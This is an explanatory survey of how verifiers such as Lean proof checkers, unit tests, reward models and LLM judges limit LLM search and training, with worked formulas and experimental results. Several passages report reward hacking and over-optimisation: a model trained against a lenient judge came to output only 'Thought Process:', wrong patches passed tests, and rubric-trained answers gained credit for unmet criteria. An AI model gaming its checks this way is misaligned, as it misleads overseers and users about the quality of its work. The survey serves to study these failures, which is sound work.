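# Sound verifiers in mathematics and code versus fuzzy verifiers in open-ended domains

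## What different verifiers certify

AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) often do better on a hard problem when they produce many attempts and a separate check picks one of them. Researchers call this check a *verifier*, which can be anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate output, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a reward model, a language model or a person. The clearest gains come from mathematics and programming, where a computer program can often do the checking. No such program exists for scientific research, persuasion or much of the work that people now give to AI agents. It is an open question how far the results from mathematics and programming apply to these other areas.

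*Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that completes proofs in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A user submits a statement with the proof left blank. A language model proposes steps, tries them in Lean and revises them. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved file. Before the service returns anything to the user, a separate tool confirms that the model has not altered the statement and replays the whole proof in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. On 2,012 benchmark entries, the first run proved 83.4%, and restarts raised that to 94.2%.

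Google's Co-Scientist has a similar overall structure, but it searches for research hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents based on the Gemini model propose, criticise and rewrite hypotheses, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system ran for longer, with no sign of levelling off.

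Both systems improve by their own measures when given more computation. The Lean service is measured by the number of theorems that now have proofs, and Co-Scientist by how often one Gemini agent prefers the later work of other Gemini agents to their earlier work. That preference may well track scientific merit, but the rating cannot establish whether it does. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that language models reliably write fluent hypotheses, and that deciding which of them are right is harder.

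### Searching and training with a verifier

Both systems do *test-time search*, which means they spend more computation on a problem by generating, scoring and selecting among candidates, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). In the simplest form, resampling, the system draws candidates until the verifier accepts one. With *best-of-N*, it draws a fixed number N and submits the one with the highest score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes the two because accepting tests each candidate separately against a criterion, while ranking only compares candidates with each other. A best-of-N system therefore submits a candidate even when all N are bad.

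In majority vote, the system submits the answer that turns up most often, so it needs no outside verifier. This suits tasks where the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter. According to *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the method does not extend easily to open-ended tasks because the answers vary too much to be grouped as the same or different.

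Step-by-step search uses the verifier before a solution is complete. In beam search, the system extends several partial solutions by one step, scores them, keeps the best few and repeats. A lookahead version, one of the standard methods in *LATTS* (2025), runs each partial solution a few steps further before scoring it. The verifier must therefore grade unfinished work, and developers train special models, called process reward models, to do this.

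In every form, a good candidate must exist and the system must pick it. *Coverage*, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is right, and it can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers the system submits. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, whose coverage reached 98% on a set of competition mathematics problems while the accuracy of a majority vote over its answers stayed near 43%.

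A verifier can also supply the reward in training. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) means training on tasks whose outputs a program can mark. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual recipe. The model writes a group of responses to one question, the verifier marks each 0 or 1, and the training algorithm makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely. A wrong acceptance in test-time search spoils one answer and leaves the model unchanged, but in training the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. One model in the survey was trained against an LLM judge that was lenient towards stock openings, and 94% of its outputs ended up being just "Thought Process:". This is an extreme case of *over-optimisation*, the point past which raising a verifier's score stops improving the quality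 it stands for, or makes it worse. Over-optimisation can also occur in test-time search, when a system picks the top-scoring answer from a very large number of candidates.

Evidence about a verifier in one role does not automatically apply to another. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges both to provide a training reward and to guide best-of-N, revision and beam search. They found that judging methods with more accurate verdicts did not always train better models.

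### False acceptances and false rejections

A verifier makes a soundness error when it accepts something incorrect, and a completeness error when it flags something correct as wrong. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) uses these customary names. A *sound verifier* never accepts an output that fails the stated criterion, though it may reject some outputs that meet it. A *fuzzy verifier* sometimes accepts bad outputs, or has a criterion that only approximates what people want.

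False rejections slow a search, whereas false acceptances can make it return a wrong answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in ten. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the right ones, resampling until it accepts an answer takes twenty attempts on average, instead of the ten needed with a perfect verifier, and the final answer is right. If the verifier instead accepts every right answer and one in nine wrong ones, the search takes five attempts on average but ends on a wrong answer half the time. A larger budget does not help, because the search stops at the first accepted answer.

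A verifier's *false accept rate* is the share of wrong candidates it accepts, which is one in nine in the second case. Its *precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are right, which is one half here. Iyengar's formula for search with errors implies that precision is the upper limit on the accuracy of this kind of resampling, however many samples the system draws.

False rejections are sometimes harmful. Stroebl and colleagues allow that a verifier might reject every correct solution to some problem, so no number of attempts would be enough, though they are unsure whether this happens in practice. Balcan and colleagues observe that the gap in harm between false acceptances and false rejections widens in step-by-step search, because the system can retry a step that was wrongly rejected but builds further steps on one that was wrongly accepted.

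### From proof checker to human opinion

The proof checker is the strictest verifier in common use. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted checker paired with untrusted search. The reference kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, while the process that finds the proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, lists the few assumptions that remain, such as the absence of bugs in the checking software.

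Anyone who can write a statement in Lean can use this verifier, even for a question that nobody has answered. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent solved 9 of the 353 open problems it attempted from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The search worked without known answers to compare against.

*Exact-answer grading* marks an output right if its final answer matches a stored key. A match is good evidence that the answer is correct but no evidence that the reasoning is. Most errors are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers in mathematics reach a precision of at least 0.99 but accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that one common grader for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, searches for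 the words "The answer is" and so rejects many correct solutions that are worded differently.

The main limitation of an answer key is that someone must already know the answer. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls the key privileged information, which exists for the questions in a training set or benchmark but not for new ones. Without it, checking a bare final answer to a competition problem can be almost as hard as solving the problem. A researcher with a key can measure a search, for instance by counting how often a right answer turned up among a thousand candidates, but a user with a new question has no key to pick out the right candidate. Coverage figures from such benchmarks are therefore easy to misread as a description of what the user would get. A model trained with a key, however, keeps what it learned when the key is gone.

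Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing shows that the program works on those inputs. Programmers often have tests for a new task, which can guide the search for a solution, but wrong programs can still pass. Gupta and Joshi cite an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises, which cut measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. An automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software.

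When a task has no tests, a model can write its own checker, but these checkers tend to err by rejecting valid solutions rather than accepting invalid ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers 19 models that wrote checkers for agent tasks. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones.

Much of code verification is therefore fuzzy, and the division between sound and fuzzy verifiers does not match the one between technical and other subjects. Even a single program can move from fuzzy to sound verification. De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, got it to pass the test suite, and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

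A *reward model* is trained to predict human preference or correctness, and its prediction serves as a score. It is available for any question at any time, and *FUSE* (2026) attributes its wide use in best-of-N to the time and money it saves on expert labels. A high score means that the candidate resembles outputs that did well in the training data. *HARPA* (2025) presents a reward model for research proposals. An automated research agent carried out a batch of proposals as Python experiments, a language model turned the outcomes into preferences between pairs, and the reward model was trained on those preferences. It can rank proposals that nobody has run, but it predicts whether an automated agent would succeed in carrying them out, which is quite different from scientific value.

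An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade outputs, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, if two merits have weights of 5 and 3 and a fault has a weight of −2, an answer with the first merit and the fault scores (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. The judge's verdicts can be wrong even though the arithmetic is exact. On a set of mathematics problems with an answer key, one LLM verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

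On open-ended tasks, no answer key exists to expose such errors, so Zhang and colleagues had to treat the majority verdict of three stronger models as the truth. An LLM judge is also limited by what it knows. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), LLM verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. A claim is not certified just because a capable LLM critic finds nothing wrong with it. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the critic has only failed to refute the claim in the attempts it made, and a mistake shared by proposer and critic would pass.

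Human opinion comes last because its criterion is the hardest to define, though people may still judge better than any model. Sometimes the opinion is itself the goal, as when a reader enjoys a story. An expert's approval of a research proposal is more like a forecast of the experiment's result. Expert ratings are also scarce. Gottweis and colleagues had automatic ratings for 203 research goals but blinded expert ratings for only 11 problems. The error rates of human reviewers are largely unknown. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives conditions under which a person with limited time can question an LLM and safely accept its claim, but they depend on how reliably people carry out each check, which nobody has yet measured for this purpose.

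### An erring verifier and a wrong criterion

A verifier is sound only relative to some criterion. A test suite is sound if the criterion is passing those tests, but fuzzy if the criterion is that the program works. Any verifier can therefore be judged on whether it errs by its own criterion and whether that criterion is what people want.

Lean can check a proof perfectly even when the formal statement is not the claim its writer intended. In the evaluation by Ganguly and colleagues, one program-verification task lacked a precondition that its theorem needed, so the statement was false and the system refuted it. The mistake, made by whoever wrote the statement, came to light only because it made the statement false. If it had made the statement trivially true, the system would have found a proof and the task would have counted as a success. Subramanian calls this danger specification risk,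 and *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) leaves it to the human authors, since the kernel cannot detect that a formal statement is the wrong mathematical claim.

Rubric grading can fail in both ways at once, because the judge can misapply the criteria and the criteria can reward the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained on medical rubrics. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% over training. A strong judge showed no such trend, so its errors were largely under control. Yet judges working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges are fuzzy verifiers too, but a gap that wide suggests that the rubric rewarded the wrong things and that applying it more accurately would not have helped.

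A verifier's criterion can also come from the system it checks. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own test cases and then checked the wrong subproblems, because the LLM it was checking had supplied those subproblems.

People use results from search to judge how far a weak evaluator can steer a stronger system. With Lean, 8,000 lines of code can hold a far more capable model to valid proofs, which seems encouraging, but this depends on a false accept rate that stays at zero however good the search becomes. Learned verifiers do not have this property. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey, which worked without an answer key, rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one.

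## How checking errors limit search

A verifier's precision sets an upper limit on a search. This limit depends on both the verifier and the difficulty of the problem, and we can find it with a short calculation.

### The success formula

Suppose a model makes N independent attempts at one problem, and each attempt is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false accept rate. The system submits an accepted answer chosen at random, or nothing if the verifier accepts none.

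An attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability s = a + f(1 − p), and an accepted answer is right with probability a/s, which is the verifier's precision on this problem. All N attempts fail the check with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system has something to submit with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Multiplying this by the precision gives:

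success after N attempts = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and a longer version for several models that share a budget. As N grows, the factor on the right approaches 1 and success levels off at a/s.

The table gives the success rate at three false accept rates for a hard problem with p = 0.01 and a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers (t = 0.9).

| Attempts | f = 0 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.10 |
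|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 59.5% | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 47.6% | 8.3% |

The ceilings are 100%, about 48% and about 8% when the verifier accepts a fraction f = 0, 0.01 and 0.10 of wrong answers. Ten thousand attempts contain about 100 right answers, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. With f = 0.01, it also accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so slightly more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. With f = 0.10, it accepts 990 wrong answers, so only about 8% of the answers it accepts are right.

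### Harder problems have lower ceilings

The same ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before checking, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p. Acceptance by the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 90 when t = 0.9 and f = 0.01. With the same verifier, the ceiling is 91% for a problem the model solves one time in ten, 48% for one it solves one time in a hundred, and 8% for one it solves one time in a thousand.

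People mostly want a large search for problems that a model rarely solves, and these problems require a very low false accept rate. To keep the ceiling on accuracy at 90%, the false accept rate f must fall about as fast as the pass rate p, to roughly 0.001 when p is 0.01 and 0.0001 when p is 0.001. A proof checker with f = 0 meets this requirement at every level of difficulty, but a learned judge that seems to work very well on ordinary problems may be nearly useless on very hard ones.

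The ceiling also limits how far a weak model can catch up with a strong one. Stroebl and colleagues point out that if a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's answers that the verifier accepts, the weak model cannot match it, however many attempts it makes.

Checking errors limit search more when a wrong answer does harm. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.01), with t = 0.9 and f = 0.01 throughout. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and computation is not counted. The first few attempts settle most of the easy problems. Later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The average score per problem peaks at about 0.38 with five attempts and falls to −0.34 with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on real programming tasks,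 where the best number of attempts was often below ten.

### Why small searches lose little

In the first two rows of the table, the columns for f = 0 and f = 0.01 hardly differ. Iyengar proves a general bound that explains this. Over N attempts, a fuzzy verifier with average false accept rate f has a success rate at most Nf below that of a verifier that accepts the same right answers but no wrong ones. When both check the same attempts, they lead to the same submission unless the fuzzy verifier accepts at least one wrong answer, and the chance of that is at most Nf.

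The actual loss is usually well below the bound, because a wrongly accepted answer does harm only when it displaces a right one. When Nf is small, the search loses roughly Nf/2 of its successes. With ten attempts and f = 0.01, it loses about 5% of them, which lowers the success rate in the example by less than half a percentage point.

The best theoretical argument for using modest search in fuzzy domains is that even a mediocre judge is quite useful where good answers are fairly common, as they may be in much open-ended work. Suppose that 30% of a model's drafts are good, and that a judge accepts 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. Four attempts raise the success rate from 30% to 58%. If the judge accepted no bad drafts, four attempts would raise it to 72%. Unlimited attempts with the fuzzy judge would reach only 66%, so the first four bring most of the benefit.

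The bound applies to how often the search ends on a right answer, though, not to how often it ends on a wrong one. The precision of accepted answers is a/s regardless of the number of attempts. In the hard example with f = 0.10, ten attempts end on a right answer 5.7% of the time and on a wrong one 62% of the time. A sound verifier would have left the user with no answer in those wrong cases, which is often much better. The argument for modest search is therefore strongest where a bad result is easy to discard, or where someone will check the output again.

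These errors are not a reason to abandon verifiers. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) proves that methods with access to a correctness signal make better use of long outputs than methods that only imitate good solutions, provided the original model's answers vary enough.

Modest search is harder to defend when the verifier checks every step. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* observes that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can build up during generation until standard methods fail. If a solution has 50 steps and each has a 2% chance of containing an error that the verifier misses, only 36% of solutions contain no such error. The formula above does not cover this case because it treats a whole solution as one attempt with one check.

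### When more judges help

An obvious remedy for a fuzzy verifier is to ask it several times, or ask several judges, and take the majority verdict. This would work very well if the errors were independent. With p = 0.01, t = 0.9 and f = 0.10, one judge gives a ceiling of about 8%. A majority of three such judges would raise it to 26%, five to 54%, and nine to 92%, which is close to the ceiling for a proof checker.

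An answer that fools one judge tends to fool the next. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability q that a randomly chosen judge accepts it. With a large panel, a majority vote accepts nearly every candidate with q above one half and rejects nearly every candidate with q below it. Adding judges therefore makes the panel more likely to accept a wrong answer that most judges believe.

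Iyengar gives an example with p = 0.4, in which 60% of wrong answers are convincing and have q = 0.75, while the rest have q = 0.05. A single judge accepts 47% of the wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. If 90% of right answers convince every judge and the rest convince none, the single judge and the panel both accept 90% of right answers, so using the panel lowers the ceiling from 56% to 50%. If every right answer instead has q = 0.6, a single judge accepts 60% of right answers and a large panel accepts all of them. Using the panel then raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%, although it still accepts more wrong answers.

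Extra judges lower the ceiling exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. In practice, adding judges can lower or raise the ceiling. Iyengar used the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of right ones by 2.6%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, going from one call to nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right ones by 7%. With 64 candidates per question, this raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

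The value of a panel of judges depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Their individual error rates don't show this, and in a domain without known answers, the judges may agree only because they make the same mistakes.

### Choosing the highest score

Many judges return a score, which a system can turn into a verdict by setting a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both t and f. The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots t against f for every possible threshold, with the strictest ones in the corner where both are close to zero. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that p and this curve fully determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-N on a given problem.

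As the threshold rises, the ratio t/f approaches the slope of the curve at that corner. The ceiling for a very large search follows the same formula as before, with this slope in place of t/f. If the strictest threshold accepts some right answers and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%. Best-of-N converges to the same limit as resampling, because the best of many candidates has a score near the top of the range. For both methods, the limit depends on the share of the very highest-scoring candidates that are right.

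Small searches depend instead on how well the judge ranks answers overall. If each candidate has probability p of being right, choosing the higher-scoring of two raises accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the area under the judge's ROC curve. This area equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Two judges with the same area can perform identically at N = 2 and very differently at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, almost any best-of-N accuracy curve at small N is compatible with a final accuracy of 0% and with one of 100%. They saw a mild form of this on school arithmetic problems, where two judges of different sizes gave the same results in small searches but different results in larger ones.

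A rising accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of how a search ten times as large would perform. On right-or-wrong tasks, adding candidates can reduce accuracy (over-optimisation) only if there is a range of scores in which higher-scoring answers are less often right. If there is no such range, the ROC curve is concave, and resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates, because it can stop as soon as one clears a score threshold.

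The ceiling may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning that rewards a model for passing the verifier and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model produces the same distribution of answers as resampling against that verifier.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether the top-scoring candidates are good depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it, and work on it has focused on how often very large errors occur. An error distribution is light-tailed if large errors quickly become extremely rare, as in the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they stay fairly common.

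Suppose one candidate in ten is good, with a true quality of 1, and the rest have a true quality of 0. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is good, for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution lies on the border between light and heavy tails, and the Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

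| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 23% | 18% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 12% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 23% | 10% |

To score 10, a good candidate needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 10. With normal errors, a 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as a 10, so the candidate is almost certainly good. With Cauchy errors, a 9 is only 1.2 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence. At a score of 100, Cauchy errors leave the candidate with about the same 10% chance of being good as a random pick. Searching more candidates raises the winning score, so with Cauchy errors the search does best with a moderate number of candidates and gets worse beyond that.

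*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for quality with an upper limit and errors independent of quality. With normal errors, best-of-N keeps improving towards the best possible quality. With Laplace errors it plateaus, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average of unselected candidates. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar contrast for quality without an upper limit. If a system accepts only candidates that score above a rising threshold, average quality can grow indefinitely with light-tailed errors but returns to its starting level with sufficiently heavy-tailed ones.

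*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation stays useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error. This could favour search in research if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest. An extreme score would then often reflect extreme merit, provided the judge can recognise it.

In these heavy-tailed cases, search does no better or worse than a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do worse than random choice, even with normally distributed errors, if bad candidates get more erratic scores than good ones. In the example above, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good candidates and 2 for bad ones. A score of 10 then almost certainly comes from a bad candidate. A judge might behave this way if it is consistent on sound, conventional work and unpredictable on strange work. One of the simulated judges in their study ranked pairs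 correctly 83% of the time and still failed like this, so good average accuracy does not rule out the problem.

The higher the scores at which a judge's errors begin, the larger a search can be before they have much effect. Gui and colleagues show that in a search over N candidates, a fault confined to the top fraction d of scores can change the expected quality of the result by at most Nd times the full range of quality. If a judge goes wrong only on its top one in ten thousand candidates, the fault changes the expected result of a search over 100 candidates by at most 1% of that range, but it may largely determine the result of a search over 10,000. This is a second reason why modest searches are fairly safe. It is also why a test with a few hundred candidates cannot show that a search over millions is safe.

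It is unclear how heavy the tails of real judges are. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed. Gui and colleagues found that the top-scoring eighth of candidates was worse than average in only 6 of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming. Both findings are somewhat reassuring, but those 65 combinations all came from tasks with checkable answers.

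Training can fail more severely than best-of-N. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a trained model can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful than it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids this failure for a broad class of reward distributions. Best-of-N can choose only among N answers that the original model produced, and for rewards in that class, the highest of N scores grows slowly with N.

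### Coverage and graded quality

Over a whole set of problems, coverage grows more slowly than the average pass rate suggests, because attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. In data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B solved competition problems on an average of 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a different model had limited benefit, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

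A system with many problems and a fixed budget should therefore choose where to spend its attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) starts from the fact that after k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of a solution, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is largest when p = 1/(k + 1), so extra attempts help most on problems of middling difficulty and little on hopeless ones. Using a related model's past results to find those problems raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20% of right answers, but it nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong ones.

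Open-ended work rarely divides into right and wrong answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets quality take any value within a range. It defines the judge's error, e, as the root mean squared error on the model's ordinary output. A coefficient C measures how rarely the model produces the desired kind of response. If such responses make up a share p of its output, C is 1/p. In the worst case, any selection method falls short of the desired quality by at least about a quarter of e√C. For a given judging error, this minimum shortfall grows as good responses become rarer.

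Huang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in quality for best-of-N is the sum of two terms. The first, roughly C/N, shrinks as N grows because drawing more candidates makes it likelier that at least one is good. The second, e√N, grows because a larger search finds more candidates that the judge overrates. With C = 10, e = 0.01 and quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the sum is lowest at about 160 candidates, where it is 0.19, and rises to 0.33 at 1,000. They also construct cases in which best-of-N does deteriorate in this way, so the growing term is not just an artefact of the proof.

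They propose a more cautious method that picks at random among candidates scoring above a cut-off, with each candidate's probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. Its guarantee does not weaken as N grows, and it matches the best achievable shortfall up to a constant factor. However, the right degree of caution depends on e and C, which a user may not know. The case against best-of-N is also still under discussion, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines it under different assumptions.

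*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* relates coverage to verification in right-or-wrong tasks by limiting how far the selected answers may depart from the model's usual output. As this limit loosens, the best attainable result improves, and the gap between it and the result of an imperfect search widens at first. Beyond a certain point the gap can narrow if t is sufficiently larger than f, and finally it stays constant. A model that can produce excellent answers therefore gains little from that ability if its verifier is weak.

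### Assumptions that fail in open-ended work

The success formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the verifier's error rates stay the same, and that every answer is either right or wrong. The last assumption is the easiest to relax, because the results on tails and on best-of-N already allow for graded quality.

The assumption of independence is more of a problem. Iyengar acknowledges that the formula leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates among the candidates, which could bias its predictions, especially for large N. Many open-ended systems, such as Google's Co-Scientist, also revise old candidates in response to a model's criticism. Later candidates have then, in effect, already been selected for approval by a model much like the judge, so the false accept rate may rise as the search proceeds, which would make the formula too optimistic.

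The error rates also change with the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on a standard set of programming exercises with fixed tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weakest model and 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. A value of f measured before a generator upgrade may therefore be out of date.

The most serious difficulty is disagreement about what counts as a good answer. All of these theorems assume that each answer has a true quality, even if nobody can see it. If two experts disagree about which research proposals are good, p, t and f have different values for each expert, and so does the ceiling. A judge could have high precision by one expert's standard and low precision by the other's. More computation cannot resolve this, and a more accurate judge can help only after someone decides whose standard it should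 follow.

Even with an agreed standard, it may not be feasible to measure the numbers. The method that Iyengar proposes for planning a search and the check that Gui and colleagues propose for the top of the score range both need a pilot set of candidates with known outcomes. In mathematics, an answer key provides these outcomes at once. For research hypotheses, someone would have to run the experiments, including those for hypotheses that the judge rejected, since t depends on how many good ones it rejected.

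## Experiments scored against known answers

With an answer key, researchers can score the same set of candidate answers in two ways. The first score, coverage, is the share of problems with at least one right candidate, which is what a perfect verifier would achieve. The second is the share for which a vote, a test suite or a learned judge picks a right candidate without using the key. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, call the difference between the two scores the generation-verification gap. It is the share of problems for which the system produced a right answer but failed to pick it.

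### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, ran the experiment that much of the later work builds on, using models from the same year. Two Llama-3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, attempted each problem 10,000 times. The problems came from school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and formal mathematics, where Lean checks the proofs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts per problem on a fifth task, repairing real software (SWE-bench Lite).

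Coverage rose on all five tasks. On the software repairs, it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Some very weak models gained the most in relative terms: Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, coverage after k attempts stayed close to exp(ak^b), with a and b both negative, so it kept rising as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. The Pythia models were an exception on the programming contests, where they solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts.

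Lean and the test suites could pick out correct samples to submit. The arithmetic and MATH problems had no such checker, so Brown and colleagues tried three substitutes: a majority vote, the answer with the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the smaller Llama model's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while accuracy with the best substitute rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

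The vote had to fail in this way, because an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts never wins a majority. Iyengar's 2026 reanalysis, in which the vote stayed near 43%, used these same samples. A reward model could in principle have found the rare right answers, but the one Brown and colleagues used did not.

Iyengar's data on MATH-500 are evidence against blaming that reward model's small size, 8 billion parameters. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers and 93% of the right ones, so acceptance by such a judge less than doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the judge made errors at those rates on a problem that the model solves one time in ten, a search that relied on the judge would return a right answer at most about 17% of the time.

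The generator's own confidence does not solve the problem either. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that choosing the most confident attempt failed on complex tasks, where uniformly high confidence often meant that the model had not explored alternatives.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

In programming, researchers can measure the mistakes of a verifier used in practice by writing a stricter one to check it. Stroebl and colleagues did this with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the exercises' original tests as the verifier and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama-3.1 family, Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, all from 2023 or 2024, although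 the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

For each model, the researchers took the programs that passed the original tests and calculated what share also passed the extended ones. This share is the precision of the tests for that model, and so the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited attempts. For some weaker models, even this limit was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For example, one task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained no decimals.

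Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for wrong programs that passed the tests. A correct program earned 1 point, submitting nothing earned 0, and the penalty was set at 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points. They shuffled each model's 200 programs a thousand times and averaged the score after each number of attempts. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, so the best policy was not to use the model.

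The result varies more across models than the paper's headline figure of "often fewer than 10" attempts suggests. For the Code Llama and Command models, errors accumulated more slowly, and much larger searches were still worthwhile when errors carried a small penalty. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The exercises are also tiny by current standards, and they come with hand-written tests, which few users have.

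The wrong programs that passed also ignored instructions about naming, comments and line length more often. The tests cannot detect this, though a user who reads the code might notice it.

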